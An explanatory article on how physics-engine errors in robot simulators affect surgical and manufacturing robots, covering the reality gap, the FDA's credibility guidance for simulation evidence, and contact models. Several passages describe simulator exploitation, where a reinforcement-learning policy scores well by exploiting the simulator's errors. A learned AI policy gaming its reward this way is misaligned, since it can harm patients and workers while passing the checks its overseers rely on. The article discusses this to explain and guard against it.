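# Safety risks of simulation errors in training and validating surgical and manufacturing robots

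## What robot simulators compute and how their errors reach people

A robot simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the things around it would move in response to a given series of commands. Engineers use simulators to train and test robot software and to plan a robot's movements, and surgeons use them to practise operations. Simulated trials don't injure anyone or stop a production line, and one computer can run hundreds of copies of the same scene at once. But every simulator simplifies the physical world, so its results are always wrong to some degree. If someone relies on a wrong result, the error can affect how a real robot moves against a patient's tissue or near a worker.

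It is much less clear how often simulation errors have hurt anyone. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory measurements in which a robot completed a task in simulation and then did worse in physical tests. Injuries are documented separately, in accident records.

### One step of a simulation

Most simulators are built around a physics engine, software that computes how simulated bodies move, touch and deform from one small time step to the next. *Simulation*, a chapter of the documentation for the MuJoCo physics engine, gives the order of the calculation.

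The engine starts from the state, meaning the position and velocity of every moving part, plus the internal condition of any motor or artificial muscle that has one. From the positions it computes where each part lies, which parts touch and how the robot's mass is spread out. From the velocities it computes damping and the forces that arise when linked parts rotate. Then comes the command, such as a signal to a motor. The engine adds the motor forces and the forces between touching bodies, and so obtains the acceleration of everything in the scene. (The rules for forces between touching bodies, friction included, are the contact model.) Along the way it fills in the readings that simulated sensors would give. Finally it integrates: it uses the accelerations to move the whole scene forward by one time step, and the cycle begins again. In symbols, with *x* for the state, *u* for the command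 and *h* for the length of the step,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t, x, u), \qquad x_{t+h} \approx x_t + h\, f(t, x_t, u_t).$$

The left equation describes continuous motion. The right one is the simplest way to approximate that motion in discrete time steps, and MuJoCo also offers more sophisticated methods.

The jumps matter most at contact. If a gripper finger closes on a steel part at 100 millimetres per second in a simulation with a two-millisecond step, it travels 0.2 millimetres per step. Unless the engine predicts contact in advance, the finger can be that far inside the steel before any contact force appears. This error is negligible for stacking boxes, but for pushing a pin into a hole with 0.05 millimetres of clearance, it is four times the clearance. Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computing time.

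MuJoCo's simulations are also deterministic, so the same inputs give the same motion every time. This helps in finding software faults, but it can mislead, because ten thousand identical successes show only that the program is repeatable, not that it is correct. The documentation adds that in many physical systems small differences grow exponentially from step to step, so two nearly identical runs eventually diverge.

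Some newer simulators, called learned simulators, skip this calculation and instead use a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers several for surgery, including one that predicts the next frames of surgical video from the robot's movements. NVIDIA's *Developing Healthcare Robotics with GPU-Native Medical Physics Simulation* acknowledges that the pictures can look right without the explicit physical guarantees of a numerical solver.

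In much recent work, the commands come from a policy, a learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning. The policy tries movements, a scoring rule gives each outcome a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that high-scoring movements become more likely. This takes a great many tries. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a framework that copies one scene thousands of times and runs the copies in parallel on graphics processors. An earlier version of this approach cut training from days to hours. For catheter navigation, NVIDIA reports experiments with 512 parallel copies and 1,500 rounds of training. Engineers call it zero-shot transfer when they then run the policy on a real robot with no further training there.

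### Four uses and their routes to harm

When a simulator is used for training, errors in its physics affect the movements the robot learns. If simulated tissue stretches further before tearing than real tissue does, a policy can learn to pull far enough to tear real tissue. A policy can also score well through behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors, which is called simulator exploitation. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that moving such a policy onto hardware can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

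A simulator used for validation affects people's judgment of a robot's movements rather than the movements themselves, so the danger is a false pass. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports a recent case from a research setting. Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at the university, described asking a humanoid robot to clear away bottles and other objects left after a procedure. The researchers built a three-dimensional replica of an operating room from recordings, tried many variations of the task in it, chose one version of the software and ran it on a physical robot in a mock operating room. If the replica lacks a condition that makes the robot fail, such as glare from a wet floor, a faulty version passes the simulation, and the physical test catches the fault only if the mock room happens to include that condition.

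A robot can pass a simulated test and still be unsafe, even when the simulator models the physics well. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that unsafe behaviour can persist in a robot that completes its task. A test that counts cleared bottles does not measure how hard the arm brushed against the anaesthesia machine. An engineer who simulates a factory cell to decide whether people may work beside the arm faces the same problem.

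Surgeons who practise on an inaccurate simulator can learn its errors. NVIDIA has an early-access module for practising gallbladder removal with a haptic device, which pushes back on the user's hands. The software represents soft tissue as a mesh and moves the mesh's points until distances and volumes are right. It can produce more than 30 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. A trainee who practises on simulated tissue that resists too little may use too much force in a real operation, even if the surgical robot is working perfectly.

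In offline planning, someone works out the motion beforehand on a model of the scene, and the robot carries it out without any learning. Harm comes when the plan does not fit the current scene. MedTech Dive describes this problem in robot-assisted bronchoscopy, where a physician steers an instrument through the airways towards a small nodule in the lung. The nodule may have shifted since the CT scan on which the physician planned the route. The manufacturer, Intuitive, has added software that compares live images with the plan and corrects the view. In a factory, the same problem arises when a technician moves a clamp by a centimetre after the programmer has finished. These plans depend mainly on geometry and may not use the contact model.

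These uses call for different evidence. According to Unberath, as reported by Health Data Management, calibration and repeatability can largely establish trust in a machine that executes a fixed plan, but a machine that chooses its own next move also needs trials across the range of conditions in which it will make those choices.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

People in the field often speak of "the" gap between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues separate two. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, whatever robot software happens to run in it. They write its two main parts as

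$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

*T* gives the probabilities of what happens next when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. *O* gives the probabilities of what the sensors will read in that state, and *D* is any measure of how much two such sets of probabilities differ. 𝔼 is an average over situations from the real environment, so nobody can compute either number from the simulator alone, and a serious error in a rare situation barely changes the average.

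The performance gap is the difference between how well one policy, π, does in simulation and in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\big|.$$

*J* is the expected sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards weighted less. The subscripts indicate whether the environment is simulated or real.

An invented example shows how weakly the two are related. A gripper has to lift a one-kilogram steel block, which weighs about 9.8 newtons. Two fingers squeeze it from opposite sides, and friction can support at most twice the product of the friction coefficient and one finger's squeezing force. *J* is the share of lifts that succeed.

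| | Friction coefficient, simulated / real | Squeeze per finger | Load the grip can carry, simulated / real | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip | 0.80 / 0.40 | 40 N | 64 N / 32 N | Lifts in both |
| Light grip | 0.50 / 0.48 | 10 N | 10.0 N / 9.6 N | Lifts in simulation, drops in reality |

With the firm grip, the simulator's friction is off by a factor of two and the performance gap is zero. With the light grip, the friction is off by only four per cent, but the policy goes from lifting the block every time to dropping it every time. The difference is how much margin the movement leaves. Aljalbout and colleagues rightly conclude that a simulator need not be exact for transfer to succeed, provided the policy tolerates the differences. In surgery, however, a firmer grip can cause injury. Forty newtons is harmless to a steel block but could crush a bowel, so a surgical policy may have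 to work with little margin, where small simulation errors can make it fail.

The performance gap is also an incomplete measure of safety. A policy that drops the block every time in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. Because the gap is an absolute value, a robot that does better in reality than in simulation gets the same figure as one that does worse by the same amount. And *J* includes only what the engineers chose to reward. If squeezing force carries no penalty, a policy that crushes the objects it picks up can have the same *J* as one that doesn't.

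### Where the errors come from

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design.

Dynamics covers how things move and push on one another. In the current release of NVIDIA's catheter simulator, the vessel walls are rigid, though NVIDIA plans deformable walls for a later release. When the catheter crosses the wall, the software puts it back inside the vessel and lets it slide along. A real artery gives way and can tear. A policy trained in this simulator can learn to steer, but it never encounters an overstretched vessel. Dynamics errors can also come from wrong values for mass or friction, from wear and heat, and from approximating continuous motion in discrete steps. Human behaviour belongs under dynamics too. Developers usually simulate people as simple figures with set patterns of movement, which poorly represent a worker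 who reaches into the cell for a dropped screw.

Perception errors are differences between simulated and real sensor readings. For example, a factory robot might pick metal parts from a bin using an overhead depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Simulated depth cameras typically return clean distances, but real ones lose data at the edges of objects, are affected by ambient light and produce noise that varies with the surface. As a result, the robot may close its gripper beside a part.

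Actuation is the step between a command and the resulting motion. Most simulators assume that a motor produces the requested force instantly. Real motors lag, gears have play, and manufacturers build in filters that outsiders often cannot inspect. As a result, an arm pressing a connector into a circuit board can keep pressing briefly after the policy sends a stop command.

System design is a looser category, and it includes a case where a safety measure widens the reality gap. Engineers often give a real robot virtual walls, which are software limits that it may not cross, but leave them out of the simulation because nothing there can get hurt. A factory policy trained without the walls was never trained on interrupted movements, so it may react badly when the walls cut a movement short.

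Published results often combine perception errors with physics errors. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found only seven that paired simulated with real results, on tasks such as retracting tissue, steering a guidewire and cutting. Success rates in simulation ranged from 10 percentage points lower than in reality to 50 points higher. If a policy works from camera images, a 50-point drop in reality could mean that the tissue moved differently from its simulated counterpart, that the software misjudged where the tissue was, or both, and the two errors need quite different remedies. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a way to partly separate them by recording the commands that a real robot received, replaying them in the simulator and comparing the two paths. This removes the policy's camera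 from the comparison, but errors in dynamics and actuation remain mixed.

### Which robots depend on simulation today

Most surgical robots in hospitals do not use simulation to act on their own, because a surgeon moves them. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, the surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci, the dominant system in chest surgery, from a console. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of 49 robots, 86% were at Level 1, where the robot only assists. Three reached Level 3, where the robot performs a task itself under supervision: the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 for prostate biopsy, the TSolution One for bone surgery and the ARTAS iX for hair transplants.

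Sources disagree about how to grade these robots. *Surgery 4.0* assigns Level 4 to robots that mill bone and to lasers that reshape the cornea, but Shahid and colleagues report no Level 4 device in clinical use. There is less dispute about what the bone-milling robots do. The surgeon approves a plan and matches its coordinates to the patient's anatomy (a step called registration), and the robot then removes bone in a programmed sequence. The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue, also follows a plan the surgeon has defined. The main risk with such machines is that the plan does not fit the patient.

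No published evidence shows that any marketed surgical robot runs a policy trained in simulation. Shahid and colleagues, who searched the research literature up to March 2026, found no report of a robot operating autonomously on a living human under reinforcement learning. That is good evidence about research but weaker evidence about products, because a literature review could miss software that a company has not disclosed. Manufacturers are interested in using simulation. BioWorld reported in March 2026 that CMR Surgical, which makes the Versius robot, had joined an NVIDIA initiative to develop its next generation of systems with data, simulation and AI.

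Factories depend on simulation far more, though mostly for planning. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,076 new industrial robots in 2024 (*Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, 2025). IMTS, a manufacturing trade show, lists three main ways to program them: with a teach pendant, offline in simulation, and by leading the arm through the motion by hand. A technician uses a teach pendant, which is a handheld control, to drive the robot to each position and store it. The robot has to stop work in the meantime, and offline programming avoids most of that interruption, according to the trade association AMT. There seems to be no reliable figure for how many robots are programmed by each method or how many run a simulation-trained policy, although researchers have used NVIDIA's simulators to train policies for industrial assembly. Robotics and Automation News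 (2025) expects programmers to specify fewer detailed motions and instead describe the outcome they want, though safety validation will still require expertise.

Regulators are still working out what to require of more autonomous robots. The FDA has authorized more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. The agency scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2 and 3 December 2026. In its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), it invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience and help it weigh the benefits of such devices against the risks.

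## Deciding what the simulation must prove

The FDA is still working out what to require of autonomous robots, but it already has a general method for judging simulated evidence about medical devices. Its guidance document *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) sets out this method for manufacturers and the agency's own reviewers. According to the FDA, manufacturers often submitted simulation results without giving a clear reason to believe the model. The guidance consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer may make its case in another way. It builds on a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40.

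Credibility here means trust in a model's predictions, based on all the available evidence. Nobody can establish it for a model in general, because a simulator that predicts the force on a gripper well may be useless for predicting when an artery tears. The method's nine steps therefore begin with the question the simulation is meant to answer.

### Question, context and risk

Step 1 is to state the question of interest, which should be about the real world rather than the model and narrower than "is the device safe?" Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist who presented the guidance in a webinar, gave the example of whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading that engineers expect.

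A hypothetical robot steers a guidewire, the thin wire that physicians push through an artery so that a catheter can follow it. Suppose tissue tests show that the safe limit for the tip's force on the artery wall is 0.5 newtons. A usable question would be whether the force stays below that limit when the robot steers the wire from the groin to the knee in adults with hardened arteries. Whether the robot steers the wire into the wrong branch is a separate question and needs its own evidence.

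Step 2 is to describe the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering the question. The description covers what the model represents, where its main inputs come from, which outputs matter and whether bench, animal or clinical data will also be used as evidence. In the first version of the example, a physics engine computes the tip force in 200 arteries from CT scans, and the highest force in each run is the only evidence on the question. Engineers must still check the engine against physical measurements, perhaps by pushing wires through instrumented tubes on a bench, but the robot itself never steers through anything physical.

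In step 3 the team rates the model risk, which is the possibility that the model leads people to a wrong decision that harms someone. The rating combines model influence, the weight of the simulation relative to other evidence, with decision consequence, the harm that could follow from a wrong answer. Decision consequence covers both the severity and the probability of that harm. Pathmanathan explained in the FDA's webinar (2024) that it depends only on the question being addressed, not on the model. The rating therefore doesn't measure how robust the model is, and model risk can be high or low however good the simulator is.

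A perforated artery can bleed severely, so the decision consequence for the guidewire robot is high. With simulation as the only evidence, the model's influence is also high, so the model risk is at the top of the scale.

### Verification, calibration and validation

In the guidance, "verification" and "validation" have separate meanings, though engineers use them loosely in conversation. Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly and how large the numerical error is. It needs no real-world measurements. If halving the time step changes the simulated tip force from 0.40 to 0.46 newtons, the first figure depended partly on the step length.

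Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits measurements, while validation means comparing the model's predictions with measurements not used to build it.

A good calibration can be mistaken for a validation, because tuning a simulator to fit one test can hide missing physics. Suppose a real wire meets 0.01 newtons of friction per centimetre of tube and another 0.2 newtons at each bend, but the simulator leaves out the resistance at bends. In a 20-centimetre tube with one bend, the real pushing force is 0.4 newtons. Engineers can match it exactly by setting the simulated friction to 0.02 newtons per centimetre, twice the true value. In a tube of the same length with three bends, the real force is 0.8 newtons, but the simulator still gives 0.4. The FDA accepts calibration results as evidence, though usually as a complement to validation.

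### Planning the evidence and judging it

In step 4 the team decides which evidence to collect. Pathmanathan lists eight kinds, here with invented examples for the guidewire simulator.

| Kind of evidence | Guidewire example |
|---|---|
| Code verification | Run cases with known exact answers to find software faults |
| Calibration | Fit the friction to forces from one set of tubes |
| Bench validation | Predict the forces in a different set of tubes |
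| In vivo validation | Predict the path of a wire in a living animal or patient |
| Population-based validation | Compare the spread of results across all simulated arteries with the spread in a group of real patients |
| Emergent behaviour | Show that the simulated wire stores twist and then whips round, as real wires do, though nobody programmed it to |
| Plausibility | Argue that the equations and assumptions suit a thin wire in a soft vessel |
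| Numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of use | Repeat the 200-artery runs with shorter steps and other realistic friction values |

The order is not a ranking. The FDA recommends that every submission address code verification, numerical error and the model's ability to reproduce real behaviour.

In Step 5, the team decides how thorough each piece of evidence must be. It breaks the evidence into credibility factors, such as the number of physical samples in a validation test, and writes a graded scale for each. The scale for samples runs from one sample, to several but too few for statistics, to a statistically relevant number. The team then picks a target on each scale to match the model risk. If the risk falls between two grades, the team chooses the higher one by default, although the FDA lets manufacturers argue for any level.

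In step 6, before testing, the team writes down why the planned evidence would be enough. The FDA suggests bringing the plan to the agency at this point through a Q-Submission, a formal request for feedback. This is probably the most useful advice in the guidance, because it commits the team to its criteria before anyone has seen a result. The team runs the tests in step 7 and uses the results in step 8 to reassess whether the evidence is enough. It checks whether the tests covered every relevant feature of the model, whether any result missed its goal, and how close the predictions come to the safety limit. In step 9 the team reports on the model's credibility, separately from its report on the simulation's results.

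### The same robot with phantom and animal tests

In the second version of the example, the robot also steers real wires through phantoms (physical stand-ins for a patient's arteries) and through the arteries of living animals. The question and the harm from a wrong answer stay the same, but the model's influence drops because the simulation now only supports the results of those tests.

| | Simulation alone | Simulation beside phantom and animal tests |
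|---|---|---|
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |
| Samples for validating the simulator | Test enough wires and tubes for statistical conclusions | Test several of each |
| Range of shapes | Include the tightest bends the robot will meet | Stay near typical arteries |
| Numerical error | Estimate it in newtons | Show that results settle as the steps get shorter |
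| Comparison with measurements | Account for uncertainty in both the simulation and the measurements | Compare the simulated and measured forces directly |

These targets are illustrative, and a team would have to justify each one. The left-hand column is mostly theoretical for a device this dangerous. At the webinar, FDA reviewer Finn Donaldson said that simulation could in theory wholly replace clinical testing for a class III device, the FDA's highest risk category, but that this would be very hard in practice. Donaldson suggested combining simulated and real clinical data as an easier option.

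The right-hand column is easy to misapply because model influence should be rated separately for each question, and one project can contain several. Laboratory animals usually have healthy arteries, and a team can build only so many phantoms, so the simulation may be the only evidence for a patient with a badly hardened, sharply bent artery. A team that rates the influence as low for every patient, based on tests in easy vessels, would set too low a standard for its simulator in the cases where the robot is most dangerous.

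Real applications don't always fit the table neatly. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) used one model of a titanium plate for broken ribs in two contexts. In the first, simulation alone had to show that adding screw holes does not weaken the plate, so the model's influence was high, and the consequence was medium. In the second, the simulation accompanied bench tests of new, pre-curved plates, and its influence was medium. Park and Lee graded 23 credibility factors and applied the stricter set of grades to both contexts. They varied only how much error they would accept, with a limit of 10% for the curved plates.

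Even the stricter set included some low targets. Park and Lee validated the model under a single test condition, the lowest grade on that scale, and with too few samples for statistical analysis. The model agreed with the bending tests to within 5% and predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. Park and Lee did not test a plate with the extra holes, and they acknowledge that doing so would add evidence. This level of validation may be reasonable for a flat metal plate in a standard bending test. A guidewire in an artery touches the wall in a different place every second, so a single test condition would provide very little evidence that a model of it is accurate.

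### A ventilation model goes through the nine steps

A machine that reads signals from a patient and chooses its own next setting is more like an autonomous robot. In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) applied the nine steps to a simulated patient on a simulated ventilator. Their model is meant for testing software that weans patients off ventilation by gradually reducing breathing support. Their example was the publicly described logic of SmartCare/PS, a commercial system made by Dräger. They assessed only the patient and ventilator model and did not run the simulated trial of the software.

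The model would replace animal experiments early in development, and the final decision would also draw on bench, animal and clinical evidence. Hennigs and colleagues rated the model's influence as medium and the decision consequence as low, which made the model risk medium-low. A prediction passed if it fell within a 90% confidence interval of the comparison data or had a mean error of at most 10%. If neither test applied, a well-reasoned justification was enough.

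The model passed five validation tests against published data on gas exchange, the control of breathing and mismatches between patient and ventilator. In another test, using recordings from four patients, the researchers fitted the model to one stretch of each recording, froze its parameters and predicted a later stretch. The model accounted for 81% to 98% of the variation in lung volume and 92% to 98% of the variation in exhaled carbon dioxide. Its lung-volume predictions were worst for the patient whose ventilator pressure changed during the later stretch, with a typical error of 118 millilitres, compared with 42 in the reference patient. A result from one patient is weak evidence, but the weaning software changes the ventilator's settings, so accuracy matters most when those settings change.

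The researchers also gave their own evidence 79 ratings, from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good), for an overall score of 2.15. The test with four patients scored lowest, at 1.58, and the review of the model's plausibility, which drew on expert opinion, scored highest, at 3.29. Averaging lets expert agreement offset thin patient data, and Hennigs and colleagues sensibly treat the overall score as a tracking tool rather than a final judgment.

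Two parts of the case are weaker. First, the researchers cite later testing as a reason to rate the influence as medium and also to rate the consequence as low. Ventilator alarms and watchful clinicians make harm less likely and can fairly lower the consequence, but counting the later tests twice lowers the model risk and therefore the amount of evidence the model needs. Second, verification is unfinished. The team ran basic checks but had not completed a full code review or a study of how the results change with the time step. Hennigs and colleagues acknowledge this and call their case provisionally complete, with all the validation to be reassessed once verification is done. Their other conclusion, that the model is fit for its purpose, is therefore premature.

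### No pass mark

Neither document specifies how accurate a simulator must be. ASME says V&V 40 is not a quantitative method for establishing credibility and leaves the decision to sound engineering judgment. At the webinar, FDA adviser Brent Craven conceded that the justification is sometimes subjective.

The tolerable error depends on the margin between the predicted result and the limit. If a guidewire simulator predicts a peak force of 0.20 newtons and the limit is 0.5, a real force 10% higher would still be far below the limit. If it predicts 0.47 newtons, a real force 10% higher would be about 0.52, and the robot would fail. A universal 10% rule would be needlessly strict in the first case and dangerous in the second.

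The drawback is that the manufacturer proposes its own pass mark. An open-ended criterion such as "a well-reasoned justification" makes it hard to say in advance what result would count as failure. Early FDA review limits this problem, but it is optional, and a factory engineer who borrows the method has no such reviewer. A team can address the problem by writing down, before the tests, a result that would make it reject the simulator.

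### Policies and learned simulators

The FDA guidance covers models built from physical laws or known mechanisms. It excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. When a model combines the two, the guidance covers only the physics-based part. FDA staff advise separating the parts as far as possible and consulting the agency early about the statistical or machine-learning part.

A physics engine falls inside this boundary, but how reviewers treat a policy trained in one depends on how engineers used the engine. If engineers tested the finished policy in the engine and submitted the results, those results are simulated evidence and the nine steps apply to the engine. If they used the engine only for training, it produced part of the device but no evidence for reviewers to assess. Reviewers then have to judge the policy as AI software, and the nine steps don't establish whether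 it chooses good movements or has learned the engine's errors.

Using the same engine for both training and validation creates a further difficulty. Engineers validate the engine under conditions they select, but training can produce a policy that exploits the simulator's errors (simulator exploitation) and operates where the engine is least accurate. The engine can therefore pass every test the engineers selected and still be wrong in the situations the policy reaches most often. A sensible precaution is to record the situations the trained policy reaches and validate the engine in them.

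The guidance does not cover a learned simulator trained only on recordings. Engineers can still compare its predictions with new recordings, but verification is harder to apply because the network solves no equations of motion and has no numerical error that shrinks with the time step. A network trained to imitate a physics engine counts as a hybrid. The guidance still covers the engine, but engineers must separately measure the error that the network adds.

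The underlying ideas could also apply to these models. The FDA has drafted a similar procedure for AI models that produce evidence about drugs, though the draft does not apply to surgical robots. According to the Digital Medicine Society's summary, sponsors define the question and context of use, rate the AI model's risk and scale their checks to that risk.

### Credible parts in a doubtful whole

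A robot simulator usually combines several models. The guidewire example needs models of the motors, the wire, the artery and the X-ray images that the robot receives. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* that the combination can be untrustworthy even when every model is credible, because tolerable errors can add up to an intolerable one and connected models can behave in ways that none of them does alone.

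Small errors in submodels can combine into a large one. Suppose the predicted tip force is the product of four quantities, each from a different submodel and each 10% too low. The prediction is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the real force, so a predicted 0.40 newtons that looks safe means 0.61 newtons on the artery. Independent errors in random directions would partly cancel, leaving a typical error nearer 20%, but this isn't reliable because submodels that engineers tuned on the same bench may well be wrong in the same direction. Errors in a robot also feed back, since a wrong image leads to a wrong movement, which changes the next image.

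Barbedienne and colleagues compared five other approaches to credibility, and found that none of them provides a systematic way to judge an assembly from its parts:

| Framework | Approach | Drawback, according to Barbedienne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-7009B | Requirements for traceable data, verification, validation and review throughout a model's life | Adds work at every change, so it suits highly critical models |
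| Predictive Capability Maturity Model | Grades a model on geometry, physics, verification, validation and uncertainty | Applies mainly to three-dimensional models |
| prostep ivip white paper | Charts a model's strengths and weaknesses for the people relying on it | Needs extending to a model's design and specifications |
| IRT SystemX questionnaire | Sets minimum scores, partly by how critical the simulation is | Relies largely on what suppliers report about themselves |
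| European rules for automated vehicles | Require evidence about the team, the proofs and the documentation | Remain general and qualitative |

V&V 40, which was not in the comparison, also lacks a rule for combining the grades of separate parts, though a team can use it to validate the assembled simulator as a single model. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* describes the same problem in trials on simulated patients, where the framework may have to combine physics-based, data-driven and rule-based submodels that each need a different kind of evidence.

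Barbedienne and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly each part of the model affects the output that matters. One technique that needs relatively little computation, the Morris method, changes one parameter at a time from many random starting points. With *p* parameters and *r* starting points it takes *r*(*p* + 1) runs, so 20 parameters and 10 starting points need 210 runs. The method can show, for example, that vessel friction matters more than motor lag. But it ranks parameters rather than whole submodels, and it cannot detect physics missing from the model, like the bends in the calibration example. Detecting missing physics requires a physical test of the complete robot, for which surgical teams at least have phantoms.

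### Both documents in late 2026

Neither document appears to have a successor yet. *Resources*, a list of current documents that Pathmanathan keeps, still gives the 2018 edition of V&V 40 and the 2023 guidance. ASME (2026) now calls the standard VVUQ 40, adding "uncertainty quantification" to the name, but its catalogue still links to the 2018 text. A new companion report, VVUQ 40.1, works through an example involving part of an artificial knee. According to the FDA's webinar panel, the standard's committee was already trying to clarify the grading scales in early 2024.

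More specific rules for robots may follow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI and surgical robots were among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. *The computational model lifecycle* says that the European Union's medical device regulation mentions computer modelling as a form of pre-clinical testing, but that no harmonised standard explains how to show that a model is credible.

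Factory engineers can also use this method. ASME considers V&V 40 general enough for other fields and lists it among its standards for advanced manufacturing. V&V 40 does not replace the safety standards for industrial robots, which set requirements for the finished cell.

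## Checking the physics engine against real contact

Surgical and factory robots do most of their work by touching things, and most of the damage they could do would also come from contact. Physics engines are least reliable when simulating contact. The calculation is routine while an arm moves freely. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, note that a modern processor can calculate a humanoid's free acceleration in a few microseconds. The calculation becomes much harder once the robot touches something.

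Real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other at short range and from microscopic bumps that stick, bend and interlock. Nobody can simulate all of this at the scale of a robot, so engines use rules that reproduce only the overall effects. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) names two such effects: surfaces do not pass through each other, and surfaces that slide against each other lose energy.

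Contact forces are hard to compute even with these simple rules. At any moment a contact point can separate, stick or slide, and the force is different in each case. Which case applies depends on the motion, which itself depends on the force. Ten contact points allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and the forces can change abruptly from one to the next.

### The two contact laws

The non-penetration condition, which engineers also call the Signorini condition, is

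$$0 \le d_{t+h} \;\perp\; f_n \ge 0.$$

Here *d* is the gap between two surfaces at the end of a time step of length *h*, and *f*ₙ is the force pushing them apart. The symbol ⊥ means that at least one of the two must be zero. So the gap can't be negative, the surfaces can push but not pull, and they push only when the gap has closed.

Coulomb's law covers friction:

$$\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n, \qquad f_t = -\mu f_n \frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|} \quad \text{if } v_t \ne 0.$$

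The friction force *f*ₜ acts along the surface, *v*ₜ is the sliding velocity and μ is the friction coefficient. Suppose a half-kilogram steel part rests on a table and μ is 0.4. The table pushes up with 4.9 newtons, so friction can resist a sideways push of up to about 2 newtons. If the push is 1 newton, friction is also 1 newton and the part stays put. If the push is 3 newtons, the part slides and friction opposes the motion with about 2 newtons. If you draw every contact force that the law permits as an arrow, the arrows fill a cone.

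Both laws are idealizations, since real bodies bend and real friction varies. But even the idealized laws take too much computation for most simulators. Beker and colleagues point out that no known algorithm solves them together efficiently in every case, and that sometimes more than one motion satisfies them. Engine developers therefore relax the laws, and each relaxation produces its own errors.

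### Springs in place of hard surfaces

One approach lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a spring and a damper. A version that the Drake simulator has used is

$$f_n = k\,\delta\,(1 + b\,\dot{\delta}),$$

where δ is the depth of the overlap, δ̇ is the speed at which it grows, *k* is the stiffness and *b* sets the damping. The force is zero when the bodies don't overlap, and it can never pull.

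A part at rest sinks until the spring carries its weight, at a depth of *mg*/*k*. Researchers once fitted a stiffness of 10,800 newtons per metre to a real plastic cube on a wooden table. With that stiffness, the half-kilogram part sinks 4.9/10,800 metres, or 0.45 millimetres, if one contact point carries it, and 0.11 millimetres if four points share the load. With a stiffness of ten million newtons per metre, roughly that of steel, it would sink 0.0005 millimetres on one contact point.

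Half a millimetre is too small to see on a screen, but it is large compared with the 0.05 millimetres of clearance between the pin and hole in the earlier example. If the hole is in the side of the part, it sits up to nine times the clearance too low, and a policy trained there learns to aim too low. The simulated walls of the hole are also soft. A sideways force of about half a newton is enough to press the pin 0.05 millimetres into the wall, so a misaligned pin that would jam in a real hole can slide in. A trained policy may also exploit such overlaps. In a grasp, the fingers sink into the object, so the simulated grip closes slightly further than a real one could.

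Using the stiffness of steel would solve this, but stiff springs need short time steps. With the simplest stepping method, an undamped contact becomes unstable once the step exceeds 2√(*m*/*k*). The limit is 14 milliseconds for the soft spring and 0.45 milliseconds for the steel one. Users who want fast simulations are therefore tempted to make everything softer than it really is.

### What a larger time step does to an impact

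Suppose the same part slides at 0.2 metres per second into a fixed stop, which the engine represents as an undamped spring of 100,000 newtons per metre. In each step the engine updates the velocity from the current force and then moves the part at the new velocity. If the part is just touching the stop when a step begins, the results are:

| Time step | Deepest overlap | Peak force | Rebound speed |
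|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 1.00 mm | 100 N | 0.80 m/s |
| 2.5 ms | 0.50 mm | 50 N | 0.24 m/s |
| 1.25 ms | 0.46 mm | 46 N | 0.21 m/s |
| Exact solution | 0.45 mm | 45 N | 0.20 m/s |

With the 5-millisecond step, the force starts only after the part has moved a millimetre past the point of contact. The engine then applies 100 newtons throughout the next step, and the part rebounds with 16 times the energy it arrived with. Such an impact would knock the part out of its fixture during an insertion, and a policy could learn to approach far more slowly than necessary. During a grasp, the closing fingers would knock the object away.

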